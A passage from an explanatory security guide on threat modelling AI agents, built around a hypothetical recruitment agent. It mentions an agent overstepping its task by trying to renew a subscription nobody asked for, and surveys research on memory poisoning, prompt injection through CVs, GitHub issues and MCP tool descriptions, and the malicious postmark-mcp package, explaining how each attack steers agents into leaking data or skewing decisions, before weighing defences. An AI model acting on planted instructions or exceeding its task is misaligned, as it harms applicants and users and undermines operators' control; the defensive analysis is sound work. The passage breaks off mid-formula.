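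Scandariato and colleagues had ten teams, 41 master's students in all, analyse the design of an online newspaper publishing system. The teams' precision averaged 0.81 and their recall 0.36, so they missed almost two thirds of the threats. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour, not counting the time spent writing them up. Another 16 students later analysed a version with login and access controls, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

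The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Spending more time didn't reliably help. One team found 53 correct threats and another found 8, though they examined different parts of the system. The recall measure was also generous, because the researchers counted missed threats against STRIDE's own catalogue, so a threat the catalogue lacked, such as prompt injection, would not have counted as missed.

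One variant of STRIDE examines each interaction between elements instead of each element, which might partly help with chained attacks. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared the two approaches with 45 students and found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour. The original experiment had found a significant difference only in recall, which was higher with the element-by-element version. Neither system was an AI agent, but the results suggest that examining components together does not necessarily find more threats.

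Attack trees have even less evidence behind them. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) mentions an experiment in which people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are short written accounts of how someone could abuse a system. The difference was not statistically significant.

Other experiments test whether people can tell real threats from false ones in an existing list. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues ran one with 98 participants, described in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*. Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, reports that people did equally well with and without a data flow diagram. In a further experiment with four groups, diagrams and advice from a language model were equally useful, and neither was better than no extra material. A team may still need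 the diagram to find the threats in the first place.

### What language models find

Early attempts to automate threat modelling had mixed results. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) adapted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to banking systems and reached 0.73 on both precision and recall. With better prompts but no extra training, the same model had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.62. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted mobile network threats into STRIDE's categories, which is easier than finding the threats, and the best accuracy was 72%. The models in both studies are well behind current ones, so these results are weak evidence of what a good assistant could do today.

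In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to AP2, a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments for their users. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that does STRIDE analysis with a language model (here GPT-5.3), once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. Its 124 entries fully covered 19 of the 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. None described a threat outside the 48. Two outside annotators concluded that the 16 missed threats were all valid and distinct from the ones the tool had found.

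STRIDE-GPT missed only one of the nine threats that involve faking someone's authority, which closely resemble ordinary spoofing. It missed four of the ten in which an attacker manipulates the meaning of a transaction, for example by planting text that the agent reads before the user authorises a payment. This fits the complaint that STRIDE handles agents' reasoning badly. However, STRIDE-GPT also missed four of the seven accountability threats, such as incomplete audit trails, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study also had trouble with repudiation, reporting about as many wrong threats as correct ones.

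The comparison favours MAESTRO because Aviv and colleagues used their own MAESTRO catalogue as the answer key. It shows what STRIDE-GPT, an automated STRIDE tool, missed, but its only evidence about what MAESTRO missed is that STRIDE-GPT added nothing. Aviv and colleagues also considered comparing their catalogue with *STRIDE-AI* and a similar method, ASTRIDE, but found no public materials that would let them reproduce either analysis.

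So there is no good evidence yet that people find more threats to agents with MAESTRO, Schneider's zones or an adapted STRIDE than with the original STRIDE. A fairer test would use a system whose weaknesses the researchers know in advance. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* does this for conventional software, comparing a language model tool with Microsoft's threat modelling tool on two deliberately vulnerable applications. OWASP has been building deliberately vulnerable agents, which researchers could use in the same way.

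Until someone does, the recruitment company can reasonably choose its methods by how well they fit the system. It could use STRIDE for the conventional parts, OWASP's six questions to decide which agent threats to look for, and attack trees for the two or three worst outcomes. Even trained teams missed most of the threats in a fairly ordinary system, so it would also make sense for two people to search separately and combine their results.

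## Finding threats to memory

The recruitment agent relies on stored memory, so its team has to look for memory poisoning, the planting of false or hostile content in what an agent will later remember or retrieve. The team can trace one memory entry from the event that makes the agent write it to the plan that the entry later changes, and ask at each step who could interfere.

An agent keeps information in several places, and a false entry lasts much longer in some than in others.

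| Kind of memory | Example in the recruitment agent | How long it lasts | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The CV the agent is reading | One session | A document the agent opens |
| Session summary | A condensed record of forty CVs | The rest of the session, or longer if the agent saves it | A document that shapes the summary |
| Long-term notes | "This manager values laboratory experience" | Until someone deletes it | A document whose content the agent thinks worth saving |
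| Shared store | Notes that every recruiter's sessions can read | Until someone deletes it | An account, or a document that any user's session opens |
| Retrieved documents | CV text in the applicant database | As long as the company keeps the file | A way to get a document into the collection |

### How a false entry gets written

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory, and an outsider can exploit all of them:

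- Someone tells the agent to remember something. Because of prompt injection, that someone can be a web page.
- The operator's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant. The attacker then needs only a plausible statement, with no instruction in it.
- The agent condenses its record when the context window fills up or the session ends. The model tends to treat repeated claims as important, so an attacker repeats the false one. A long document can also trigger the condensing while the hostile text is still in view.
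- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. If the task included a hostile step, so does the procedure, and some agents then refine the procedure around that step each time they use it.

Dash and colleagues tested these routes on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 cases. The attacker controlled only content that the agent read. Their "attack success rate" counts a case as a success once the hostile entry is in memory, which happened in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. They then opened a new session and measured how often the stored entries affected what the agent did. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a success rate for the complete attack of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

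Both agents ran the same model, so the gap comes from the design of their memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw sees a stored entry only if it searches for one. In many of the cases, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block instead of letting a tool fetch it, so the rates could differ in real use.

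Screening incoming text misses many attacks. The best of four injection detectors caught 84% of attacks that contained telltale wording and 43% of those that didn't. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) shows how much damage attacks without such wording can do. For each of 120 questions from a standard memory test, Karunanidhi added three short, false exchanges, such as one giving the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These made up 1.2% of the stored text, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

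The memory system had a four-stage filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it stopped none of the 360 false entries. Nothing in the text of the entries showed that they were false. To detect a wrong number of playlists, a filter would need access to the user's actual number.

### How the entry comes back

Most memory systems search by similarity. Software converts the current request and every stored entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the entries closest to the request. This search doesn't check whether an entry is true, so an attacker who can guess a future request can write a false entry that resembles it and is likely to be returned. Karunanidhi's false entries reused the wording of the questions, and one of them ranked first every time.

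The same weakness affects the document collections that an agent searches. An attacker who gets a document into the collection doesn't have to get the agent to save anything. Karunanidhi cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted texts per target question. Its developers had tuned the texts against the search system, while Karunanidhi wrote plain sentences in one pass. Anyone can add a document to the recruitment agent's collection by applying for a job.

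### What an ordinary user can do

AgentPoison, an early attack from 2024, required direct write access to the agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't need this access. It works on agents that save each request together with their reasoning and later use similar records as examples. The attacker is a normal user, but the attack requires all users to share one memory.

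Suppose the agent looks up medical records. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent reasons from that claim and saves the exchange to its memory. The attacker then sends similar questions with less and less of the claim, and the agent keeps repeating the reasoning because its saved exchanges support it. The memory ends up containing ordinary-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B, so a doctor who asks about A gets B's prescription.

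Across three agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the injection attempts worked, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests produced the attacker's reasoning, but the agents' memories were almost empty at the start. On one medical dataset, success fell from 69% to 31% when ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, while on another medical dataset and a shopping task it stayed above 80%. A busy agent may therefore be harder to poison than the overall results suggest, but relying on this would be unwise.

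*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an agent's memory that needs only one message. One part of the message contains words typical of a topic, such as health, so that the memory system files the message under that topic and retrieves it later. The other part is a string that an algorithm has adjusted piece by piece until the model produces the attacker's chosen output wherever the string appears in a long prompt.

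The reported success rate of 76.6% covers only requests where the memory system retrieved the planted message. Across all requests on the topic, the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time on one memory system, MemoryOS, and 18.1% on another, MemGPT. The retrieval rate also fell over time, from 61% for the first request on a topic to 35% over the first fifty.

InjecMEM's attacker also needs a copy of the model to tune the string. A string tuned on one small open model failed completely on larger and smaller models of the same family, although a string tuned on two sizes together worked on others. The attack is designed for systems that store messages word for word. The recruitment company rents its model, and the agent writes notes in its own words, so a plain false statement in a CV is a more likely threat than a tuned string.

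### MemoryTrap

Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco found a way to poison Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a Cisco researcher, calls the case MemoryTrap.

A developer asks Claude Code to set up someone else's published project. The agent offers to install the software packages the project needs, and the developer approves. One package runs a script during installation, as many legitimate packages do. The script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine and changes a setting so that attacker-controlled text enters the context before each prompt. It also adds a command that turns automatic memory back on whenever the developer starts the agent.

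Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gives most weight. In Cisco's demonstration, an agent with poisoned memory advised a developer to put a secret key directly into shared source code and gave no warning. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

Anthropic also argued that scripts running as the user are meant to be able to change settings and memories, and that users must vet what they install. This is reasonable, because an attacker who can run code on a developer's machine could do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory. The case still matters to a threat modeller because the developer approved a package installation and got a permanent change to the agent's behaviour in every project.

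### How a memory changes a plan

A stored entry does harm when the agent reads it while deciding what to do. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, call this a memory control flow attack. They write the agent's control flow, its tool calls in order, as $\tau$. An attack succeeds if, during a later and harmless task,

$$\tau \models \pi_{adv} \quad \text{and} \quad \tau \not\models \Pi_{safe}$$

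The attack counts as successful when the agent's tool calls follow the attacker's stored policy $\pi_{adv}$ and break the system's own safety policy $\Pi_{safe}$. Storing $\pi_{adv}$ alone does not count.

The researchers took 36 tools from each of two popular frameworks for building agents and gave each tool a safe version and a risky one. They got the agent to save a preference for the risky version, cleared the conversation, and gave it an ordinary task. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of tasks. In a harder test, a stored entry made them run steps in a forbidden order, such as making a transfer before auditing it, in 53% to 69% of tasks. With harmless memories or none, the models never chose the risky tool or ran steps in a forbidden order.

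The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time when the researchers removed the agents' standing instruction to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. Condensing each conversation before saving it cut the share of hostile entries that reached memory to between 61% and 64%, but every entry that got through still worked. Corrections typed into the conversation didn't last. The agents went back to the risky tool as soon as a later task retrieved the entry, so a team that finds a poisoned entry has to delete it.

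### The false preference

An applicant for a laboratory job has a certificate from a small training company that few employers have heard of. In the covering email, the applicant mentions in passing that the hiring manager considers this certificate essential. The sentence is visible and contains no instruction.

The recruitment agent has standing instructions to save useful facts about what hiring managers want, so it saves this claim. The note doesn't record where the claim came from. A week later, the agent tidies its notes and merges the claim with something the manager actually said, that laboratory experience matters. The merged note reads as if the manager had said both.

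Five weeks after the first application, the manager opens another vacancy. The agent searches its notes for the manager's name, finds the merged entry, and adds a step to its plan to check each CV for the certificate. The applicant, who has applied again, ranks first, and someone better qualified doesn't get an interview. The session contains no hostile text, the agent has used only permitted tools, and it can give a plausible reason for its ranking.

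Whether an agent would save the note depends heavily on its model. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six current models on documents containing false details about invented companies. Llama 4 Maverick saved something from all 50 plainly worded documents, GPT-6 Luna from 37 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from five. Blunt wording, such as an order to ignore an earlier setting, made the five models other than Llama much less likely to save anything, so an attacker would do better to use plain wording.

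### Controls and their costs

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act when the agent writes a memory entry, when it reads one, or just before it acts on one. Motwani's experiment measures the defences' drawbacks as well as the protection they give. Each model faced 150 planted items over 60 simulated sessions as an office assistant that pays invoices and sends reports. With no defence, those items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama. The planted items were simple and were not designed to get around the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

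Source labels record which document or person an entry came from. When Motwani only showed the labels to the models, attack success fell to 0% or 1% for four of them but was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. Motwani then had the surrounding software enforce the labels, so that an entry from an outside document couldn't start an action until the user confirmed it. Every attack then failed on five of the models, while about 5% succeeded on Llama, all because the simulated user approved a bad request.

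With no attack under way, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user to 86%, from between 89% and 100%. An agent had to ask the user once about each genuine fact from outside before it could rely on that fact. An agent that keeps needing new outside facts would therefore ask more often than one that reuses a few.

Enforcement might not help the recruitment agent unless its developers think carefully about what counts as an action. Motwani's rules covered requests that moved money or sent data, but exempted drafts. A ranking does neither, so a developer could easily treat it as a draft. The false preference would then change the ranking without triggering a request for confirmation. The company should require confirmation before an untrusted note affects anyone's score.

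Labels can also get lost when an agent merges or summarises its notes, as happened to the manager's. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore takes an entry's authority from the platform's records, regardless of the summary's content. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) similarly objects to defences that judge an entry by its content or chain of derivation, because an attacker can alter both. Giving every merged note the lowest trust level of its parts is safer, but in Motwani's test users' genuine statements became untrusted and expired, and the models asked for the same details again. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate avoided this.

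It is tempting to use labels to push untrusted entries down the search results. Karunanidhi tested a system that adds a weighted trust score to a weighted similarity score. A trusted entry beats an untrusted one only if the untrusted entry's advantage in similarity is below

$$\frac{w_t \times 0.7}{w_s}$$

where $w_t$ is the weight on trust, $w_s$ is the weight on similarity, and 0.7 is the gap between the two trust scores. With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit is 0.175. The false entries had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy recovered from 30% to 48%. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources, the same weights hid all of them, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Nearly everything the recruitment agent knows about applicants comes from their CVs, so this control could make it useless.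 Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested the idea.

Giving each user a separate store keeps one user's false records from reaching another, which would block MINJA in its basic form. It would also contain the spread that Habler describes in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), where a poisoned entry passes from one user's session to another's or to a helper agent. But recruiters would no longer benefit from what the agent learned with their colleagues. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can still take over a user's account. Separate stores also don't stop the false preference, because the agent reads the CV in the recruiter's own session. Separating notes by vacancy would keep the false preference from reaching the next vacancy, but managers would have to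 repeat their real preferences for each one.

Another design separates memory by role, with the developers' rules in one store and users' preferences in another. Xu and colleagues found that this alone left attack success between 50% and 100%. When they added an instruction that rules always outrank preferences, attack success fell below 9% for GPT-5 mini, but it ranged from 3% in one framework to 58% in the other for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 64% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Separate storage doesn't necessarily protect the agent's planning, because the contents of both stores end up in the same prompt, and the model sometimes treats a forcefully worded preference as a rule. This design would help the recruitment agent even less, since the false note looks like a preference, belongs in the preference store and contradicts no rule.

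Asking someone to approve each write to memory would probably have caught the false preference if the right person had seen the request. The hiring manager would find it odd to be asked to confirm a preference for an obscure certificate, with an applicant's email as the source. A busy recruiter who doesn't know the manager well might approve it. Asking about every note also takes time and teaches people to approve without reading, so Motwani's software asks only when an entry is about to affect what the agent does. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attack success on Llama rose to 15%. No real people took part, so the result doesn't show how often a real recruiter would approve a bad request. Approval also fails if an attacker can write to the memory files directly, as in MemoryTrap.

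Expiry limits how long a false entry can stay in memory. If notes from outside documents expired after a month, the false preference would have been gone before the second vacancy. But genuine facts expire too, and partly for this reason, the agent in Motwani's test couldn't find a detail it needed in between 1% and 7% of requests under the enforced defence. Expiry also doesn't stop an attacker who plants a false entry just before the victim's request. It has to cover the agent's own notes as well. When Motwani applied expiry only to the original text from tools, it made no difference, because the notes based on that text remained.

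Snapshots are dated copies of the memory that let a team return to an earlier state. They help most when the team knows roughly when the poisoning happened. Restoring a copy from before the first application would remove the false preference along with five weeks of genuine notes. If the notes carry source labels, the team can instead delete everything that came from the suspect email. Motwani tried such deletions at the end of each run. They removed every planted item when there were labels, but left between 67% and 93% of the saved items when there weren't. Deleting by label can also remove too much. Motwani's labels covered whole sessions, so a genuine fact from the same session would have been deleted as well. Neither method reverses decisions the agent has already made, so the company would still have to redo the second ranking and possibly contact the candidate who lost an interview.

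### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of the recruitment agent, or of any agent with persistent memory, should ask:

- What makes the agent save something, and can text from a stranger do it?
- Who records the source of each entry, the model or the software around it?
- What happens to the source when the agent merges or summarises entries?
- Does the agent load its memory into every session, or only search it when needed?
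- Whose sessions can read an entry that one user's session wrote?
- Which decisions can an unconfirmed entry affect, including scores, rankings and drafts?
- Can a script or another program change the memory without going through the agent?
- Could the team delete everything that came from one document, and find every decision that relied on it?

The team can test the last question by planting a harmless false note and trying to trace it. If the team can't, it is unlikely to trace a note that an applicant planted.

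Some signs of poisoning are visible in the memory entries themselves. In TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint proposes raising an entry's risk score if it contains phrases meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", or introduces an unfamiliar web domain, contact or supplier. If an entry contradicts an existing one, Forcepoint would hold it back until the user confirms the new one. It would also give payment details and security contacts extra scrutiny, whatever their source.

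The false preference might pass all of these checks, so the team should also look for preferences that the person concerned never expressed, and for rankings that change when the job requirements haven't. A deleted note that comes back suggests that its source is still in the collection or that another note contains the same claim. Managers do change their minds, and the quickest way to check a suspicious preference is to ask the manager.

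## Finding threats to tools and their permissions

A false note in the recruitment agent's memory does harm only when the agent acts on it, and the agent acts through its six tools. For each tool, the team needs to know what a call may read, change or send, and on whose authority. The authority is easy to overlook because a call passes through several systems before it takes effect, and each may check something different.

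### How a tool call gets its authority

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to score one new application. In the kind of design that OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends, the authority to do this passes through six steps:

1. The recruiter signs in, so the company knows who is asking.
2. The agent's software signs in under its own identity, separate from the recruiter's.
3. The company's login service issues a task token, a temporary digital pass that records the recruiter, the agent and the purpose.
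4. When the model requests a database lookup, the software exchanges the task token for a narrower pass that works only for that database and that kind of request. The model never sees either pass.
5. The tool sends the request and the narrower pass to the database.
6. The database checks whether this agent, working for this recruiter on this task, may open this file. It then returns the file or refuses.

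The recruitment agent skips steps 3 and 4. Its software attaches the service account's permanent key to every database request. At step 6, the database can confirm only that the service account is allowed to open files, and this account is allowed to open all of them. The database can't check who asked for a file or why.

An action can correctly pass a permission check and still fall outside the agent's task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The payment rules may allow the supplier and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

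### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a case involving GitHub, a website where developers store code. Anyone can report a problem on a public project, so an attacker files a report with hidden instructions. An agent working for the project's owner reads the report and follows the instructions. It opens the owner's private code, which the attacker can't access, and copies it into a proposed change that outsiders can see.

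The recruitment agent could be a deputy for a hiring manager who asks for files from other vacancies, or for an applicant who hides instructions in a CV. Having the agent inherit the permissions of whoever is using it would stop the manager, because the database would refuse any file that the manager's own account can't open. It wouldn't stop the applicant, because the recruiter who asks the agent to score the CV can open every file, so the agent can too.

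Microsoft's incident response team describes the same problem in a finance department. An analyst asks an agent a routine question about one supplier, and hidden instructions make the agent also collect the last thirty unpaid invoices. The agent can do this because it inherits the analyst's permissions. An employee needs broad access over a year of work but rarely needs much of it for any single task.

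A credential's scope, the set of operations it allows, is also often too broad. Mailgun, an email delivery company, advises customers to create a separate key for its agent tools, limited to the operations they need. The tools include no delete operations, so an injected instruction cannot make an agent delete anything with them.

Tools with narrow permissions can still cause harm when an agent combines them. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves sensitive data to a temporary file with one tool and emails the file with another. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives an example in which one tool looks up records in a database and another updates a project page on GitHub. Each tool is harmless on its own, but using one after the other can move private records to an outside service.

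### A permission table for the recruitment agent

A permission table lists what each tool can do now and what a particular task needs. Here the task is to score one CV.

| Tool | Can read | Can change | Can send data to | Needed to score one CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Every application and reply | Nothing | Nobody | One application |
| Web reader | Any public page | Nothing | Any website, inside the address it opens | Pages about the applicant's former employers |
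| Notes | Every note | Every note | Nobody | Notes about this vacancy |
| Applicant database | Every file and score | Every score | Nobody | This applicant's file and score |
| Outgoing email | Nothing | Nothing | Any address | Nothing |
| Calendar | Interviewers' diaries | Every interview | Anyone it invites, and the calendar's supplier | Nothing |

The web reader needs no account. The other five tools all use the service account, so nothing currently enforces the limit in the last column.

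To leak data, an attacker needs a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out. The mailbox, notes, database and calendar contain private data. The web reader, email and calendar can send it out. That makes $4 \times 3 = 12$ pairs, which a team can check in an afternoon.

The database and email are the most worrying pair of tools. Together they allow the leak from the earlier attack tree, in which a hostile CV makes the agent read a rival's file and email the details to another applicant. Both steps work because the service account may open every file and send email to any address.

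The agent doesn't need email to score a CV, so the company can switch email off during scoring and limit the agent's database access to that applicant's file. Invitations are harder to protect because the agent has to read an address from the database and then send an email. A rule against using those tools in that order would block every invitation. The company needs a rule about which database details can go into an email, such as allowing an email to an applicant to contain details only from that applicant's own file. The simplest way to enforce this is a fixed template with blanks for a name and a time, which leaves hardly any room for another applicant's details.

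### The three-property test and the Rule of Two

Willison's test, described earlier with EchoLeak, is a quick way to spot a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile content and a way to send data out. A single tool can have all three, as the GitHub tool did. According to Willison, when researchers demonstrated data thefts that used this combination, suppliers usually responded by closing the route out. A company that combines tools from several suppliers has to find and close those routes itself, because no supplier knows what else the agent can use.

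Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a database record, and Willison's test doesn't include this property. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work autonomously. Meta wants its actions to be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

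Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

The recruitment agent has all three properties and can't give up any of them completely, but it can divide the work between sessions. One session, with no access to other applicants' files, could open a CV and record a score. A second session could read the scores and contact details and send the invitations without opening a CV. Only a number would pass from the first session to the second, and a number can't contain hidden instructions the way a written comment could. The applicant's name could also contain them, so ordinary software should copy the name into the invitation without showing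 it to the model.

Splitting the work this way protects the rival's file, but a hostile CV could still raise its own score. Meta says the rule doesn't cover lesser effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. An unfair score could decide who gets the job, so the hiring company shouldn't treat it as a lesser effect.

Both tests also miss some destructive actions. If the company removed every way to send data out, the recruitment agent would pass Willison's test, but instructions in a CV could still make it overwrite every rival's score. Meta's rule would flag that agent because overwriting scores changes state. However, the rule would permit an agent that reads strangers' emails and manages a calendar with nothing confidential in it, unless the team considered the calendar a sensitive system. A hostile email could make that agent cancel every interview.

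Persistent memory creates another gap. Meta counts properties per session, so a poisoned note saved in one session can reach a later one that appears to have no untrusted input. Agents can also cause damage by mistake, which Meta says the rule does not cover.

OpenAI suggests also asking what the most serious effect is that the agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the recruitment agent, the answers include cancelling all the interviews and changing all the scores, neither of which sends any data out.

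### Tools from outside suppliers

A supplier that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to the agent. The model reads each tool's full description, while users often see only a short version.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) shows how a hostile supplier can use a tool's description to steal data. The security company built a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read secret keys from the user's computer and include them in an extra field when calling the tool. Cursor, a coding agent, followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call but didn't display the full contents of that field.

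In a second experiment, the researchers also connected the same agent to a trusted email tool. The adding tool's description contained false instructions for using the email tool, and the agent sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent didn't have to call the hostile tool for this to happen, because the tool's description was in the same prompt as everything else and could affect how the agent used any other tool.

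A supplier can also replace a harmless tool description after the user has approved it, because some agents don't notify the user of the change.

#### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) combined these weaknesses. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that they controlled. At first, the second server offered a harmless tool that returned a random fact. The next time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions for the agent to change the recipient of WhatsApp messages and add the user's earlier chats to them.

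When the user next sent a message, the agent sent the chat history to the attacker's number through WhatsApp. It asked for confirmation first, but the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. The stolen chats were out of view, far to the right of the greeting, and the window didn't show a scrollbar.

In a follow-up, the researchers obtained the user's contacts without the hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing hidden instructions. This was slightly harder because they had to imitate the format in which the agent received messages. An approved list of tool suppliers wouldn't have prevented this attack.

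These were demonstrations on the researchers' own systems. Microsoft's invoice case is also a constructed scenario, in which a developer changes the description of an approved tool and the agent sends the invoices to that tool's server. Microsoft says such techniques were used against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it doesn't identify any victims or say how many there were.

#### postmark-mcp

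The malicious postmark-mcp package reached real users. Postmark delivers email for other businesses. Somebody copied the code of its MCP server and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark confirmed the impersonation and said it had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

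ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the package's upload to 15 September 2025 and the hostile version to 17 September, so the fifteen harmless versions covered about two days. These dates don't support Koi's description of a tool that became trusted infrastructure over a long period. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September.

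The number of victims is also uncertain. ThaiCERT counts 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. It therefore estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but admits that these figures are guesses. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies that people had already installed kept working.

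The model generated a call to send an ordinary email, and ordinary code then added the extra recipient, without any prompt injection. The three-property test would be falsely reassuring here, because the attack works even if the agent never reads a stranger's text. Reviewing only the tool's description wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

More cases followed. In November 2025, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed three versions of an MCP package from Postman, an unrelated company, as malicious (*MAL-2025-190909*, 2025). OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated the official MCP server for a popular database and sent out the name of the user's computer as soon as the user installed it.

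A tool can also become riskier without any bad intent. Postmark's genuine server began with four tools, only one of which sent email. It now has 24, including some that can edit or delete email templates. Postmark labels the tools that change or destroy something, which helps. But if a company approved the Postmark connector a year ago, its agent may now be able to do much more than the company approved. OpenAI recommends keeping new functions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

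### Comparing the controls

Pinning means fixing the version of a tool that an agent may use. The software stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description or code, and refuses to run the tool if the fingerprint changes. This would have stopped the changed description in the first WhatsApp experiment. It would have protected postmark-mcp users only if they had pinned a version from the first two days. Anyone who installed the package later would have pinned the malicious code. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody reviews the new version.

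A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and networks a tool can reach. It matters most for agents that run code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites an evaluation in which more than 75% of hostile commands ran successfully on agents without a sandbox. But a sandbox wouldn't have helped against the WhatsApp attack, which used only tools that the agent was supposed to use. Special hardware can hide an agent's data from the cloud company that runs it, but Forough and colleagues point out that this protection doesn't extend to outside tools.

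A list of allowed destinations can fail to prevent data theft when the attacker is a legitimate recipient. The applicant who wants a rival's file has given the company an email address, and the agent needs permission to send email to that address. In Microsoft's scenario, the invoices went to a server that the company had put on its list of approved servers.

Where the software checks a rule also matters. Instructions in the prompt are the weakest form of control, since hostile text can override them. A check between the model and the tool is better, but it would have missed postmark-mcp, which added the hidden recipient after that point. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For email, this means having the mail server check the final list of recipients and reject unexpected ones.

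| Control | Rival's file sent to an applicant | WhatsApp, with the changed description | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions per task | Stops it during scoring | Helps if sending a message gives no access to old chats | No effect, because the tool has to send email |
| Rules enforced outside the model | Stop it if they connect the file to the recipient | Stop it if they compare the recipient with the user's choice | Work only at the mail server |
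| Sandboxing | No effect | No effect | Little effect, because the copy left as ordinary email |
| Allowed destinations | No effect, because the applicant's address is allowed | Stops it if only known contacts are allowed | Works only at the mail server |
| Pinned versions | No effect | Stops it | Helps those who pinned a harmless version |
| Human approval | Works if the approver sees whose data is in the email | Failed, because the window hid the stolen chats | No effect, because the request looks normal |

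No single control in the table works in every case. For the recruitment agent, per-task permissions and a rule that links the file to the recipient would be most effective against attacks by applicants, while a check at the mail server would protect best against a dishonest supplier.

### AgentGuardian: learning the rules from normal use

Writing rules for each task takes a lot of work. Abaev and colleagues cite research in which strict rules on tools brought the attack success rate close to 0%, but they consider it impractical to list every acceptable input by hand. Their system, AgentGuardian, learns the rules instead.

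Users first run the agent on ordinary tasks while AgentGuardian records its tool calls. It then works out which tools may follow which, what acceptable inputs look like, and normal ranges for things such as the time of day. Later, a call to tool $T$ with input $x$ and circumstances $a$ may run only if

$$\text{path}(T) \wedge \bigvee_{k} R_{T,k}(x,a)$$

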